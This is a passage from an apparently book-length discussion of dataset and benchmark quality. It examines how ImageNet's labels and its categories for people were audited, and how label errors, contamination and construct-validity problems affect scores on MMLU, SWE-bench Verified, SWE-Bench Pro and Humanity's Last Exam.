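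Authors sometimes don't know who labelled their data, because companies that supply labellers may refuse to identify them. One of the 30 dataset makers interviewed could not find out exactly what the labellers earned because the figures were confidential. Yet labellers can contribute expertise. A participant whose project involved labelling styles of building got much better answers from local people who knew the architecture. By the standard Ousidhoum and colleagues used in their survey, a substantial contribution of this kind would deserve authorship.

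Someone who labels violent or hateful posts may prefer to stay anonymous, so naming everyone is not always right. A modest alternative is to identify people by number and group, as NIST's records do for the writers of the digits. This keeps their names private but lets a later user see that 48 people wrote almost half of a famous test set. Such a record doesn't help anyone get a job, so fair pay matters more for most labellers.

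Maintainers have a different problem, because they do their work after the list of authors is fixed on publication. Wake Vision, a set of almost six million images for detecting people, shows how valuable that work can be. Its creators organised public competitions to improve it, and the first produced a technique that cut the share of wrong labels in the larger training set from 15.2 to 9.8 percent. Relabelling everything by hand would have cost an estimated $600,000.

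López-Moreno and colleagues propose a way to credit contributions made to code after publication. Researchers who independently reproduce a published result would submit a report, and after peer review the journal would add a badge to the original article linking to their work. A journal could do the same for people who correct a dataset, so that anyone looking up German Credit would find Groemping's version. But badges may not bring much attention. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a study of an existing scheme, in which checked code and data generally did not make articles more visible, although a badge for making them available was associated with better long-term access. Their proposal would also link only the first two successful checks of each article, but a dataset that people use for 30 years will need more than two maintainers.

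## What was found when ImageNet was examined

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, became the standard test of image recognition in the 2010s, and few datasets have had so many people look for faults in them. Some asked whether it ranks models in the right order, and others whether a high score means a model can recognise what the labels name. Critics of its pictures of people asked whether anyone should have made that part at all. These questions can have different answers, so defenders who find ImageNet useful and critics who find it badly made may both be right.

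### From a word list to a competition

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English that began at Princeton University in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning, such as "car" and "auto", and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a chair is a kind of seat and a seat is a kind of furniture. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues set out to illustrate WordNet's nouns with photographs. They presented the dataset in 2009, and it grew to about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

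*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team collected and checked the images. They entered the name of each category into several search engines. To get more results, they added words ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the names into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Most of the results were wrong, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a set of candidate images with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on the ones that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, and harder categories needed more votes.

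ImageNet's workers could only accept or reject the label that had been used to search for each image. They saw no alternatives, and many of the dataset's later problems stem from this.

From 2010 to 2017, the team ran a yearly competition on 1,000 of the categories. The competition dataset eventually had about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are secret, so most researchers report scores on the validation images, which serve as the test set in the studies below. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether models could tell similar things apart. As a result, dogs make up more than a tenth of the benchmark.

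A team led by Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto easily won that year's competition with AlexNet, a neural network. According to *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* in Communications of the ACM, neural networks and large datasets have developed together ever since, and people still advertise new datasets as "the ImageNet of" their field. The paper that introduced ImageNet had over 76,000 citations by November 2024.

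### The categories for people

The full ImageNet collection had more than 2,800 categories for people. Kate Crawford, of the AI Now Institute, and the artist Trevor Paglen spent two years studying the categories in hundreds of image collections, how they were organised, and how individual pictures fitted them. In their September 2019 essay *Excavating AI*, they report that ImageNet's labels for people included racist and sexist slurs. A picture of a child in sunglasses had the label "failure, loser", and one of a woman asleep on an aeroplane had the label "snob". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although a person's appearance doesn't show their academic rank.

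ImageNet Roulette was an online program built to show what ImageNet's labels for people do. It used a model trained only on the people categories. Visitors uploaded a photograph, and the program found the face and returned a label. According to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019), some people got "woman" or "person", others got labels such as "microeconomist", and many got racist ones.

The demonstration does not show that any product worked this way. Crawford and Paglen acknowledge that researchers mostly used ImageNet to recognise objects and rarely discussed the people categories. The competition had three categories for people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), although they write that it had none. Their criticism therefore applies much more to the full collection than to the part used in the competition. But the people in the photographs had a grievance even if nobody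 trained a model on their pictures, because the team had taken the pictures from the web without asking, and some had been publicly available with insulting labels for ten years.

Stanford University had taken the images of people offline in January 2019, eight months before the essay appeared. Members of the original team then reviewed the categories and reported the results in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019). Twelve graduate students flagged any category that was offensive or that might offend if misapplied, such as a religion. They flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories. The flagged categories contained 600,040 images, about half of the images of people. The team said it would remove all of these.

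Crowd workers then rated how easily they could picture each of the remaining 1,239 categories, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Only 158 categories averaged 4 or more, and Yang and colleagues advised against training models on the rest. The ratings were imperfect, since "daughter" scored 5 even though the only part of being a daughter that a photograph can show is being a woman.

Yang and colleagues also explain how workers came to approve pictures for categories that can't be judged by sight. A search engine returns the most distinctive pictures for a word, so a search for "Bahamian" finds people in traditional costume. Each picture seems to fit the label, so the workers approve it. A model can then do well on the category for the wrong reason. In one experiment, a model correctly identified 89 percent of the test images for "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times) because many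 of the pictures showed old artefacts.

The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper problems. They had argued that there is no neutral way to sort people into categories, so deleting the worst ones leaves open who should decide on the rest. Twelve students from one university department are a small group to decide this, though Yang and colleagues invited the public to report more categories. Yang and colleagues also left consent out of the review because they considered it beyond its scope. The ImageNet team later blurred the faces of people in the background of other images, which protects their privacy while still allowing a model to recognise objects such as a barber's chair.

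Emily Denton and four colleagues studied ImageNet's history instead of its contents. In *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), they read the main texts about ImageNet's creation to find out what its makers had taken for granted. They found that the makers believed accumulating more data is good in itself, assumed computation can establish what images mean, and habitually kept the labellers' work out of sight.

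About 49,000 people in 167 countries labelled ImageNet, according to *Datasets*. Crawford and Paglen put their average speed at 50 images a minute, which left no time to look up, for example, the difference between a polecat and a ferret. Reading documents can't reveal how much the makers' assumptions affected the labels.

### Counting the wrong labels

ImageNet's makers had checked 1,500 of the competition's test images, found five errors, and concluded that 99.7 percent of the labels were right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found far more errors. They used confident learning, the technique MIT students program in their lab, to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets. Two of the three worked at Cleanlab, which sells software for this purpose, but they did not rely on software alone. Five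 crowd workers looked at each flagged ImageNet image and decided whether it matched the original label, the label a model suggested, both or neither.

| Decision on the flagged ImageNet images | Images |
|---|---|
| The original label was right | 2,524 |
| The suggested label was right instead | 1,428 |
| Both labels were right | 597 |
| Neither label was right | 293 |
| No majority for any answer | 598 |

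Northcutt and colleagues counted everything below the first row as an error, for a total of 2,916 images, or 5.8 percent of the test set. The error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent across the ten datasets. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had the lowest rate, at 0.15 percent, and QuickDraw, a set of doodles from an online game, had the highest, at about 10 percent. The crowd workers' checks cost $1,623 in total.

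The software also missed many errors. Experts examined 1,934 ImageNet images, spending an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with five seconds for crowd workers. They found fault with the labels on 41 percent of the images the software had flagged and 16 percent of the others. Since the software had not flagged 89 percent of the test set, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that nearly 20 percent of the set's labels are wrong.

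About half of that 20 percent is pictures that show both objects, where the original label is incomplete but not false. Excluding those pictures, about 9 percent of the labels are plainly wrong, going by the experts' figures. The makers had asked only whether the labelled object was in the picture, so a picture of two objects would have passed their check. This explains part of the gap between their 0.3 percent and the later figures, but not the 9 percent.

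Some of the other label errors may come from annotators' lack of expertise. For *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues hired a specialist to check four categories of animals in the weasel family. The specialist confirmed 68 percent of the labels for minks, 44 percent for weasels and 32 percent for polecats. Only one of the 50 images labeled "black-footed ferret" showed that species, and 40 showed domestic ferrets.

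Some images have no single correct label because ImageNet's categories overlap. ImageNet has one category for laptops and another for notebook computers. It has two for sunglasses because the workers misunderstood "sunglass", which in WordNet means a lens for starting fires. Kisel and colleagues also compared several earlier attempts to correct the test set. More than one study had checked 57 percent of the images, but the studies agreed on the labels for only 33 percent of the full set. A single error rate for ImageNet is somewhat misleading, since it depends on how the checkers define each category and treat pictures of several objects.

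### A second test set and the defence of benchmarks

The best evidence that ImageNet is a good guide to which model is better, despite its many errors, comes from the rebuilt test set. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) took new photographs from Flickr, one of the original sources, that were uploaded at around the same time as the original images. They gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. Their main new test set had 10,000 images, ten for each category.

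Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, but it only moved from first place to third, and AlexNet was 64th on both tests. A simple formula predicts the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 70 percent on the old test would score about 57.5 percent on the new one, and a model that scores 80 percent would score about 68.6 percent. A 10-point lead on the old test therefore grows to about 11 points on the new one.

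This result is evidence against the most obvious suspicion, that researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the images in the old test. If they had, the newest models would have lost the most accuracy, since their makers had seen the most results from earlier attempts. Instead, the newer, better models lost slightly less. *Datasets* suggests that one reason is that researchers usually publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous record, so they learn little from the test set about models that fall short and have less chance to exploit its quirks.

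Recht and colleagues traced the lower scores to the choice of images. For each candidate image, they recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object. They then made two more test sets from images with higher agreement. All three sets had correct labels, but the scores differed by about 14 points.

| Average share of workers who accepted an image | Change from the original accuracy |
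|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

A statement such as "this model recognises 83 percent of images" therefore means little without a description of the images. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept this in *Datasets* and base their defence of benchmarks on how they rank models. An engineer choosing a model for a new task will train it on other data anyway, and mainly needs to know which kind is likely to do best. A benchmark can indicate this even if its scores are too high. The three writers think benchmarks work partly because researchers use them to answer questions about algorithms, not about the objects in the images. Hardt's example of ImageNot, the noisy web dataset on which models kept their ImageNet ranking, supports this view.

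Methods that do equally well on one benchmark can differ on another. In the 1990s, an older technique called the support vector machine did as well as neural networks on handwritten digits, which was one reason researchers lost interest in neural networks. Neural networks later turned out to be clearly better on ImageNet. Both benchmarks may have ranked the methods correctly for their own tasks, but the digit results were a poor guide to choosing a method for photographs.

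### When wrong labels change the ranking

A little algebra shows how many errors a ranking can survive. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong. A model's measured score is then

score = (1 − e) × accuracy on correct labels + e × agreement with wrong labels.

Suppose 6 percent of the images are wrongly labelled, and two models get 90 and 89 percent of the correctly labelled images right. Those images contribute 84.6 points to the better model's score and 83.7 to the other's, a lead of 0.94 points. The weaker model can overtake only by matching the wrong labels more often. Each extra percentage point of these labels that it matches adds 0.06 points to its score, so it must match about 15.7 percentage points more of them than the better model does. If the better model matches 10 percent of the wrong labels, the weaker one must match nearly 26 percent.

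In general, the weaker model needs extra agreement of more than (1 − e)/e times its deficit. The table applies this rule to the different error counts for ImageNet.

| Share of wrong labels | Extra agreement needed to overcome a 1-point deficit | To overcome a 0.2-point deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% (clear replacement label) | 33.5 points | 6.7 points |
| 6% (crowd workers' count) | 15.7 points | 3.1 points |
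| 9% (experts, without pictures of both objects) | 10.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 20% (experts, all problems) | 4.0 points | 0.8 points |

Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 models on the 1,428 images with a clear replacement label. The models matched the original, wrong labels between 6.5 and 19.6 percent of the time, so the largest difference between any two was about 13 points. At an error rate of 6 percent, that difference is too small to overcome a 1-point deficit. The models with better overall scores also tended to match more of the wrong labels, which increases their lead. These results help explain why correcting the whole test set left the ranking largely unchanged.

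On those 1,428 images alone, correcting the labels nearly reversed the models' ranking. NASNet-large, a big model, matched the largest number of wrong labels but ranked 29th on the corrected ones, matching 66 percent. ResNet-18, a small model, matched the fewest wrong labels and ranked first on the corrected ones, matching 82 percent. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labellers' habitual mistakes. The selection of images may also have contributed. The paper lists a ResNet-50 as the model that flagged ImageNet's labels and suggested the replacements, which would have given similar models an advantage. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 took the top two places.

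Their abstract also claims that ResNet-18 would be more accurate than ResNet-50 overall if such mislabelled images rose by 6 points, to about 9 percent of the test. That 9 percent figure seems much too low. ResNet-18 led by 8.7 points on those images, so if they made up 9 percent of the test, that lead would add only 0.8 points to its overall score, and ResNet-50 normally leads by about six. By the same arithmetic, the two would be equally accurate if around 40 percent of the test images were mislabelled in this way.

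Label errors matter when models have similar scores, as they do near the top of a mature benchmark. They also matter for individual categories, because some have far more errors than others. The error rate for black-footed ferrets is 98 percent, so a weaker model can overcome a 1-point deficit in accuracy on correctly labelled images by agreeing with the wrong labels only 0.02 points more often. A wildlife biologist looking for a model that recognises this animal should ignore the model's ImageNet score.

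Comparing models is riskier when they were trained on different data. The models that Recht and colleagues tested were all trained on ImageNet, so they could all have learned its peculiarities. OpenCLIP was trained on other images and their captions, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with the category names. It got 48 percent of the "canoe" images right. When Kisel and colleagues changed the name to "kayak", it got 100 percent, because every test image labelled "canoe" shows a kayak. A model that had learned this labelling mistake would not have lost those points.

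### What a good ranking leaves open

The canoes also show that a benchmark can rank models without measuring the ability it is meant to test. If all the models in a comparison learned from the same photographs, the one that best distinguishes "canoes" from other things may well be the best at recognising boats in general. Its score would still not measure how often it recognises a canoe. Likewise, 34 of the 50 test images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires, so a model could score 68 percent in that category by learning to recognise that building alone.

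Paullada and colleagues describe a related problem with the task. Workers confirmed that an object was somewhere in the picture, but a model has to name the one object given as the label. Kisel and colleagues found an image labelled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least 11 other categories, including a desk, a printer and a keyboard. A model that answers "desk" gets no credit, even though the picture shows one. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15 to 21 percent of the test images show objects from several categories, and suggest accepting any correct answer. That would make the score a better measure of recognition, whether or not it changed the ranking.

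It is unacceptable to label a stranger's photograph with an insult, however reliable the ranking or accurate the score. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan expect that removing every image with a person in it would hardly change the ranking of models, provided the number of categories and images stayed the same. They had not tested this, but if they are right, ImageNet's makers could have kept nearly all of the benchmark's scientific benefit while avoiding most of the harm to the people pictured.

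This defence does not cover everyone who uses ImageNet. Many engineers adapt models already trained on it to their own tasks, so the dataset's faults may carry over into products. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan therefore recommend separate versions of a dataset for comparing algorithms and for building products. The first could stay fixed for decades, while the second would change whenever somebody found a harm.

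### Obstacles to correction

Researchers know about these faults and have corrected many of the labels, but the old test set is still in use, partly so that new results can be compared with earlier ones. Kisel and colleagues note that more varied images of planetariums would be easy to collect, but using them would break that comparison.

This obstacle is smaller when the old models are still available. Recht and colleagues ran more than 60 models on their new test set, mostly using code or trained models that others had released, and produced a new ranking that included models from before AlexNet. A corrected ImageNet could come with a similar table, though it would lack results for models that nobody released.

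Copies are harder to remove than the originals. When the images of people disappeared from Stanford's website, the list of their original web addresses was still available, and many people already had the files. Olga Russakovsky, a member of the ImageNet team, told Communications of the ACM that withdrawing such a widely used dataset would have been nearly impossible. The history of MS-Celeb, a collection of about 10 million photographs of faces, supports her view. Microsoft withdrew it in 2019, but a conference workshop used a reduced version almost six months later. Crawford and Paglen add that complete withdrawal prevents outsiders from examining the data behind systems that are still running. Restricted access for researchers might be a reasonable compromise, though it would not recall existing copies.

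The last obstacle is the lack of a funded owner. The team that made ImageNet has reviewed the people categories and blurred faces, but outside groups with projects of their own have done most of the work on wrong labels. None of them can make its version official. Kisel and colleagues think the field may be heading towards several competing sets of labels and scoring rules, in which case researchers could choose the version that suits their model.

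The work is modest for a dataset this important. If two experts each spent 67 seconds on every one of the 50,000 test images, they would need about 1,860 hours in total, or roughly one person's working year. They would need more time to settle disagreements, and someone would first have to define the categories, such as what counts as a weasel. A research group could probably fund this once, but it would be harder to find an institution willing to publish the result as the new standard, re-test the old models, and keep correcting the labels.

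## Errors found in language-model benchmarks

Errors in language-model benchmarks are often harder to find than errors in ImageNet. Most people can quickly learn to tell a canoe from a kayak, but few can check a virology question or judge whether a program's tests are fair. Researchers have nevertheless re-examined three widely used benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to chemistry. In SWE-bench Verified, models must fix bugs in real software. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has questions that its makers meant to be hard even for experts.

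| Test | Items | Items checked | Checkers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 5,700, chosen at random | 14 experts | About 6.5% of the whole test faulty |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that a strong model often failed | At least six engineers per task | 82 faulty |
| HLE | 2,500 | All | Outside experts, Alibaba staff and AI models | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

### Wrong answers in MMLU

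Graduate and undergraduate students helped collect MMLU's questions from free online sources, but its makers documented little about how they were checked. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had experts re-examine 100 questions from each subject and trace them to their original source where possible. More than 9 percent of the sampled questions were faulty. The sample gave small and large subjects equal weight, and the estimate for the whole test was 6.49 percent.

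The errors were concentrated in a few subjects. The experts found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions, 26 percent of those on logical fallacies and more than 20 percent of those on college chemistry. About a third of the virology questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. In one of them, the marked answer for preventing Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa, so a model that chose a more sensible measure lost the point. Many errors probably arose when software copied questions from textbooks. In chemistry, the software sometimes turned part of a long question into option A and dropped option D.

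Without the faulty questions, the virology scores of ten leading models rose from between 55 and 60 percent to between 86 and 93 percent. The large changes in ranking that Gema and colleagues also report, such as one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 moving from 16th place to first, are less impressive than they sound. Only 43 virology questions remained, so the best of the ten models beat the worst by just three questions, and four models tied for first. The earlier ranks also came from a much longer list of models.

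Faulty questions can't explain another of their examples, in which GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91 to 43 percent when only sound questions counted. Even if GPT-4 had matched the answer key on every faulty question, 84 percent of the questions would have had to be faulty to cause that drop. A mistake in reading the model's answers is a more likely cause. The audit is therefore good evidence that MMLU's scores were too low in some subjects, but weak evidence about which model was best.

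### Tests that reject correct repairs

A programmer can fix a fault in many ways, so a software benchmark can't simply compare a model's answer with a key. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes fault reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair. Hidden tests check whether its changes fix the fault without breaking anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

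OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 82 tasks. In 49, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, they checked for features not mentioned in the task. The other seven had various other faults.

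One task is to make a diagram-drawing program show the type of each variable. The hidden tests load a function called "get_annotation", the name the original programmer happened to choose. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a model that solves the problem correctly but chooses another name fails. In another task, the tests cover three fault reports, but the model receives only one of them.

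The 82 faulty tasks are 59.4 percent of those reviewed but 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark. The benchmark's true share of faulty tasks may be higher, because OpenAI did not review the other 362. The tests for those 362 can be passed, since o3 passed them reliably, but some may accept incomplete repairs. Three engineers reviewed each of the 82 faulty tasks in 2024, and all 82 were still included in the benchmark. Perhaps it is hard to predict which correct solutions a test will reject before seeing a few dozen attempts.

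### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model's training data included the test items or their answers. SWE-bench is especially prone to this because the original repairs are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a setting called "edit_only", which the task didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting was introduced around version 4.1 of the software.

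OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task, trying to draw out memorized material. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced another fix from a short hint.

GPT-5 had the solutions while it asked the questions, so its questions could have revealed them. OpenAI used another model to check for this and had people read the examples it published. The recalled repairs are stronger evidence than the "edit_only" case, since a human engineer might also remember a setting from the release notes. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorised or how many points memorisation added to its score.

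Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. A test that requires a function name missing from the task description rejects most correct solutions but accepts a memorised one, so memorisation helps a model most on tasks with unfair tests. Gema and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same effect in MMLU. On professional law and formal logic, models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. The models may have memorised the wrong answers, though some faulty questions were only unclear, and their listed answers may have been reasonable.

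### How Humanity's Last Exam selected for errors

By the time HLE appeared in early 2025, leading models scored above 90 percent on MMLU. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain how they made HLE harder in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes. The organisers accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, and reviewers with graduate degrees helped reduce these to the 2,500 in the public test.

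A filter that keeps only the questions models fail will keep hard questions, but also questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80 percent of the sound ones. If no model matches a wrong key, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 bad ones. This raises the share of errors from 5 to 21 percent before reviewers see the questions.

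In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set a five-minute limit on checking and didn't require reviewers to verify answers completely, so some errors remained. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a developer of AI tools for science, combined human and AI review and found that about 29 percent of answers in those subjects conflicted with published research or were misleading. The benchmark makers' own audits gave lower figures. Experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of answers in one audit and about 18 percent in another that concentrated on health-related subjects.

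In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen language models, checked the whole public test. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, while several models attempted it eight times. Two teams of experts then separately proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and Alibaba's own experts made the final choice. The team left 689 questions as "uncertain", often because nobody available had the knowledge to settle them.

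One wrong key concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The acceptance probability is

min(1, P_target / P_draft),

where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities that the checking model and the drafting model give to the piece. If the same model does both jobs, the two are equal and the answer is 1. The original key gave "less than 1", because graphics chips may calculate the probabilities slightly differently in the two roles. Its writer had a point about real machines, so a clearer question might have prevented the dispute.

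Many of the 1,143 revised questions had only a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so not all of them count as errors in the test. Counting only the questions whose wording or answer changed gives a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues found that revision raised GPT-5.2's score by 38.04 points on these questions and by 9.95 points on the full text-only test, so these questions must make up about 26 percent of that test (9.95 / 38.04).

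| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The corrections broke a tie but otherwise left the order of the seven models in the comparison unchanged. The gaps between models changed, with Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, for instance, shrinking from 7.1 to 4.9 points.

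The weaker models did surprisingly well on the changed questions. Grok 4.1 got 43 percent of them right, but only about 24 percent of the rest of the test. The filter could explain this, because a question with a wrong key passed it no matter how easy the question was. But the experts could also see models' answers and proposed repairs, and may have favoured them. Having other experts answer the changed questions without seeing any AI output would show which explanation is right. Some of the uncertain questions may also have wrong keys, which complicates the comparison.

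The type of problem varied by subject. Among questions that did not pass the initial check, 38 percent of the answers in biology and medicine were wrong, as were 37 percent in mathematics. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the checkers could not confirm most of the answers as right or wrong.

### Why errors matter more near the ceiling

A fixed number of faulty questions does little harm while models fail most of a test, but it can account for most of a very good model's failures. If a share e of the questions is faulty and a model with score s gets all of those wrong, they make up e / (1 − s) of its failures. The following figures use MMLU's error rate of 6.49 percent.

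| Score | Failures | Share of failures due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 30% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% |
| 93.5% | 6.5% | 100% |

A model can score above 93.5 percent only by matching the key on faulty questions, whether through luck, memory or a good guess at what an unclear question meant. Gains beyond that point would be poor evidence of a better model. The table overstates the problem somewhat, because models do match the key on some faulty questions, but it shows why MMLU is no longer much use for comparing the best models. As with ImageNet, a ranking can hold despite many errors if the scores are far apart, but near the ceiling they are close together.

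Models were closer to the highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified than they appeared to be. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to solve, the highest score a model could legitimately get would be 83.6 percent. The record by February 2026 was 80.9 percent, so faulty tasks could have accounted for up to 86 percent of the best model's failures. OpenAI began its audit partly because scores had risen by only six points in six months, and it wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible for the slow progress.

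### AI models as checkers

In 2024, language models were poor at finding benchmark errors. In Gema and colleagues' best set-up, Claude 3 Opus received passages from Wikipedia along with each MMLU question. It caught 83 percent of the faulty questions, but its other scores imply that roughly five out of six questions it flagged were false alarms, which an expert would have had to read through to find the faulty ones.

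OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a much better result later in 2026 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software test that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task. Separately, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made a final judgement on their findings.

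The engineers judged 249 of the 286 flagged tasks (87 percent) to be broken, while the agents and researcher confirmed 200 (70 percent). By the engineers' count, the other 37 flags were false alarms. If the 445 tasks that the filter passed were all sound, it wrongly flagged 37 of 482 sound tasks, or about 8 percent. But nobody gave those 445 tasks the deeper review, so some may be broken, which would make the false-alarm rate higher.

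The engineers had to form their own view of a task before reading the filter's analysis, but they could use the analysis afterwards, so they were not completely independent of the AI. The comparison with 2024 also makes the newer method look better than it is, since a flag is more likely to be right when about a third of the items are faulty than when about 9 percent are, as in the re-examined MMLU sample. Still, a filter that leaves engineers with 286 tasks instead of 731 saves them most of the work. Agents can also run a program to see what a test rejects, but they can't check a question about Ebola that way.

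The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, above the limit of about 66 percent that would apply if every broken task were impossible. Some broken tasks were passable because their tests were too lenient. Leniency was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the agents' figure. Counting those tasks as passable raises the limit only to about 75 percent, so models must also have passed some tests that supposedly demanded unguessable details. They may have guessed well or remembered the original code.

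### Whether a test measures what it names

A test with a perfect answer key can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test's scores support claims about the ability it is supposed to measure, such as "reasoning". Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. The paper appeared in the NeurIPS dataset track, which welcomes such critiques.

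Researchers searched 46,114 papers from six conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts read the 445 that qualified. For each benchmark, the experts asked what ability it was supposed to measure, what task it used to test that ability, how it scored the answers, and what its makers concluded. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and a model scores only if its final answer matches exactly.

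Seventy-eight percent of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fifty-three percent offered evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and fewer than 10 percent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Sixteen percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so most readers couldn't tell whether a one-point lead was due to chance.

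The choice of questions can also mislead. AIME, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers, even if every answer in the key is right. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the range of possible questions and sampling from it, and testing separately for skills such as following a required answer format.

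Their percentages depend on judgement. On 46 papers that two people read, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test may also be good even if its paper offers no evidence of validity. A more direct check is to compare the scores themselves, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) sets out to do for 56 benchmarks. Two tests of reasoning should rank models similarly, and neither should just repeat the ranking from a test of something else. If a "reasoning" score correlates more closely with a trivia score than with other reasoning scores, the test is probably mislabelled.

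### Corrected versions and who uses them

Gema and colleagues published their work as a separate dataset, MMLU-Redux, and left the answers in MMLU unchanged. They found that some of the errors had been carried over into MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. A year and a half later, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* still used MMLU scores to show that older tests had become too easy for models.

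After HLE's release, its makers invited corrections from the public, offered a bounty for finding errors and planned a continually changing version called HLE-Rolling. FutureHouse released a vetted set of biology and chemistry questions, and Alibaba released HLE-Verified and reported its own models' scores on it. Readers now need to know which questions an "HLE" score covers, since GPT-5.2's score differs by ten points depending on the set used.

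OpenAI stopped reporting scores on its software test, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. Removing the 82 faulty tasks would not have been enough to repair the test, because models had also memorised repairs from it. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after finding that about 30 percent of the tasks in that test were broken. It now wants experienced developers to write tasks from scratch.

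Benchmarks go out of use so quickly that repairing them is hardly worth the effort. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months as OpenAI's preferred measure, and SWE-Bench Pro lasted less than a year. Checking benchmarks also takes a lot of skilled labour. The original review of SWE-bench required about 5,100 judgements by engineers, the 2026 audit at least 828, and the audit of SWE-Bench Pro another 1,430. HLE covers more than 100 subjects, with questions on topics as different as Biblical Hebrew and hummingbird tendons, so checking it requires experts from many fields.

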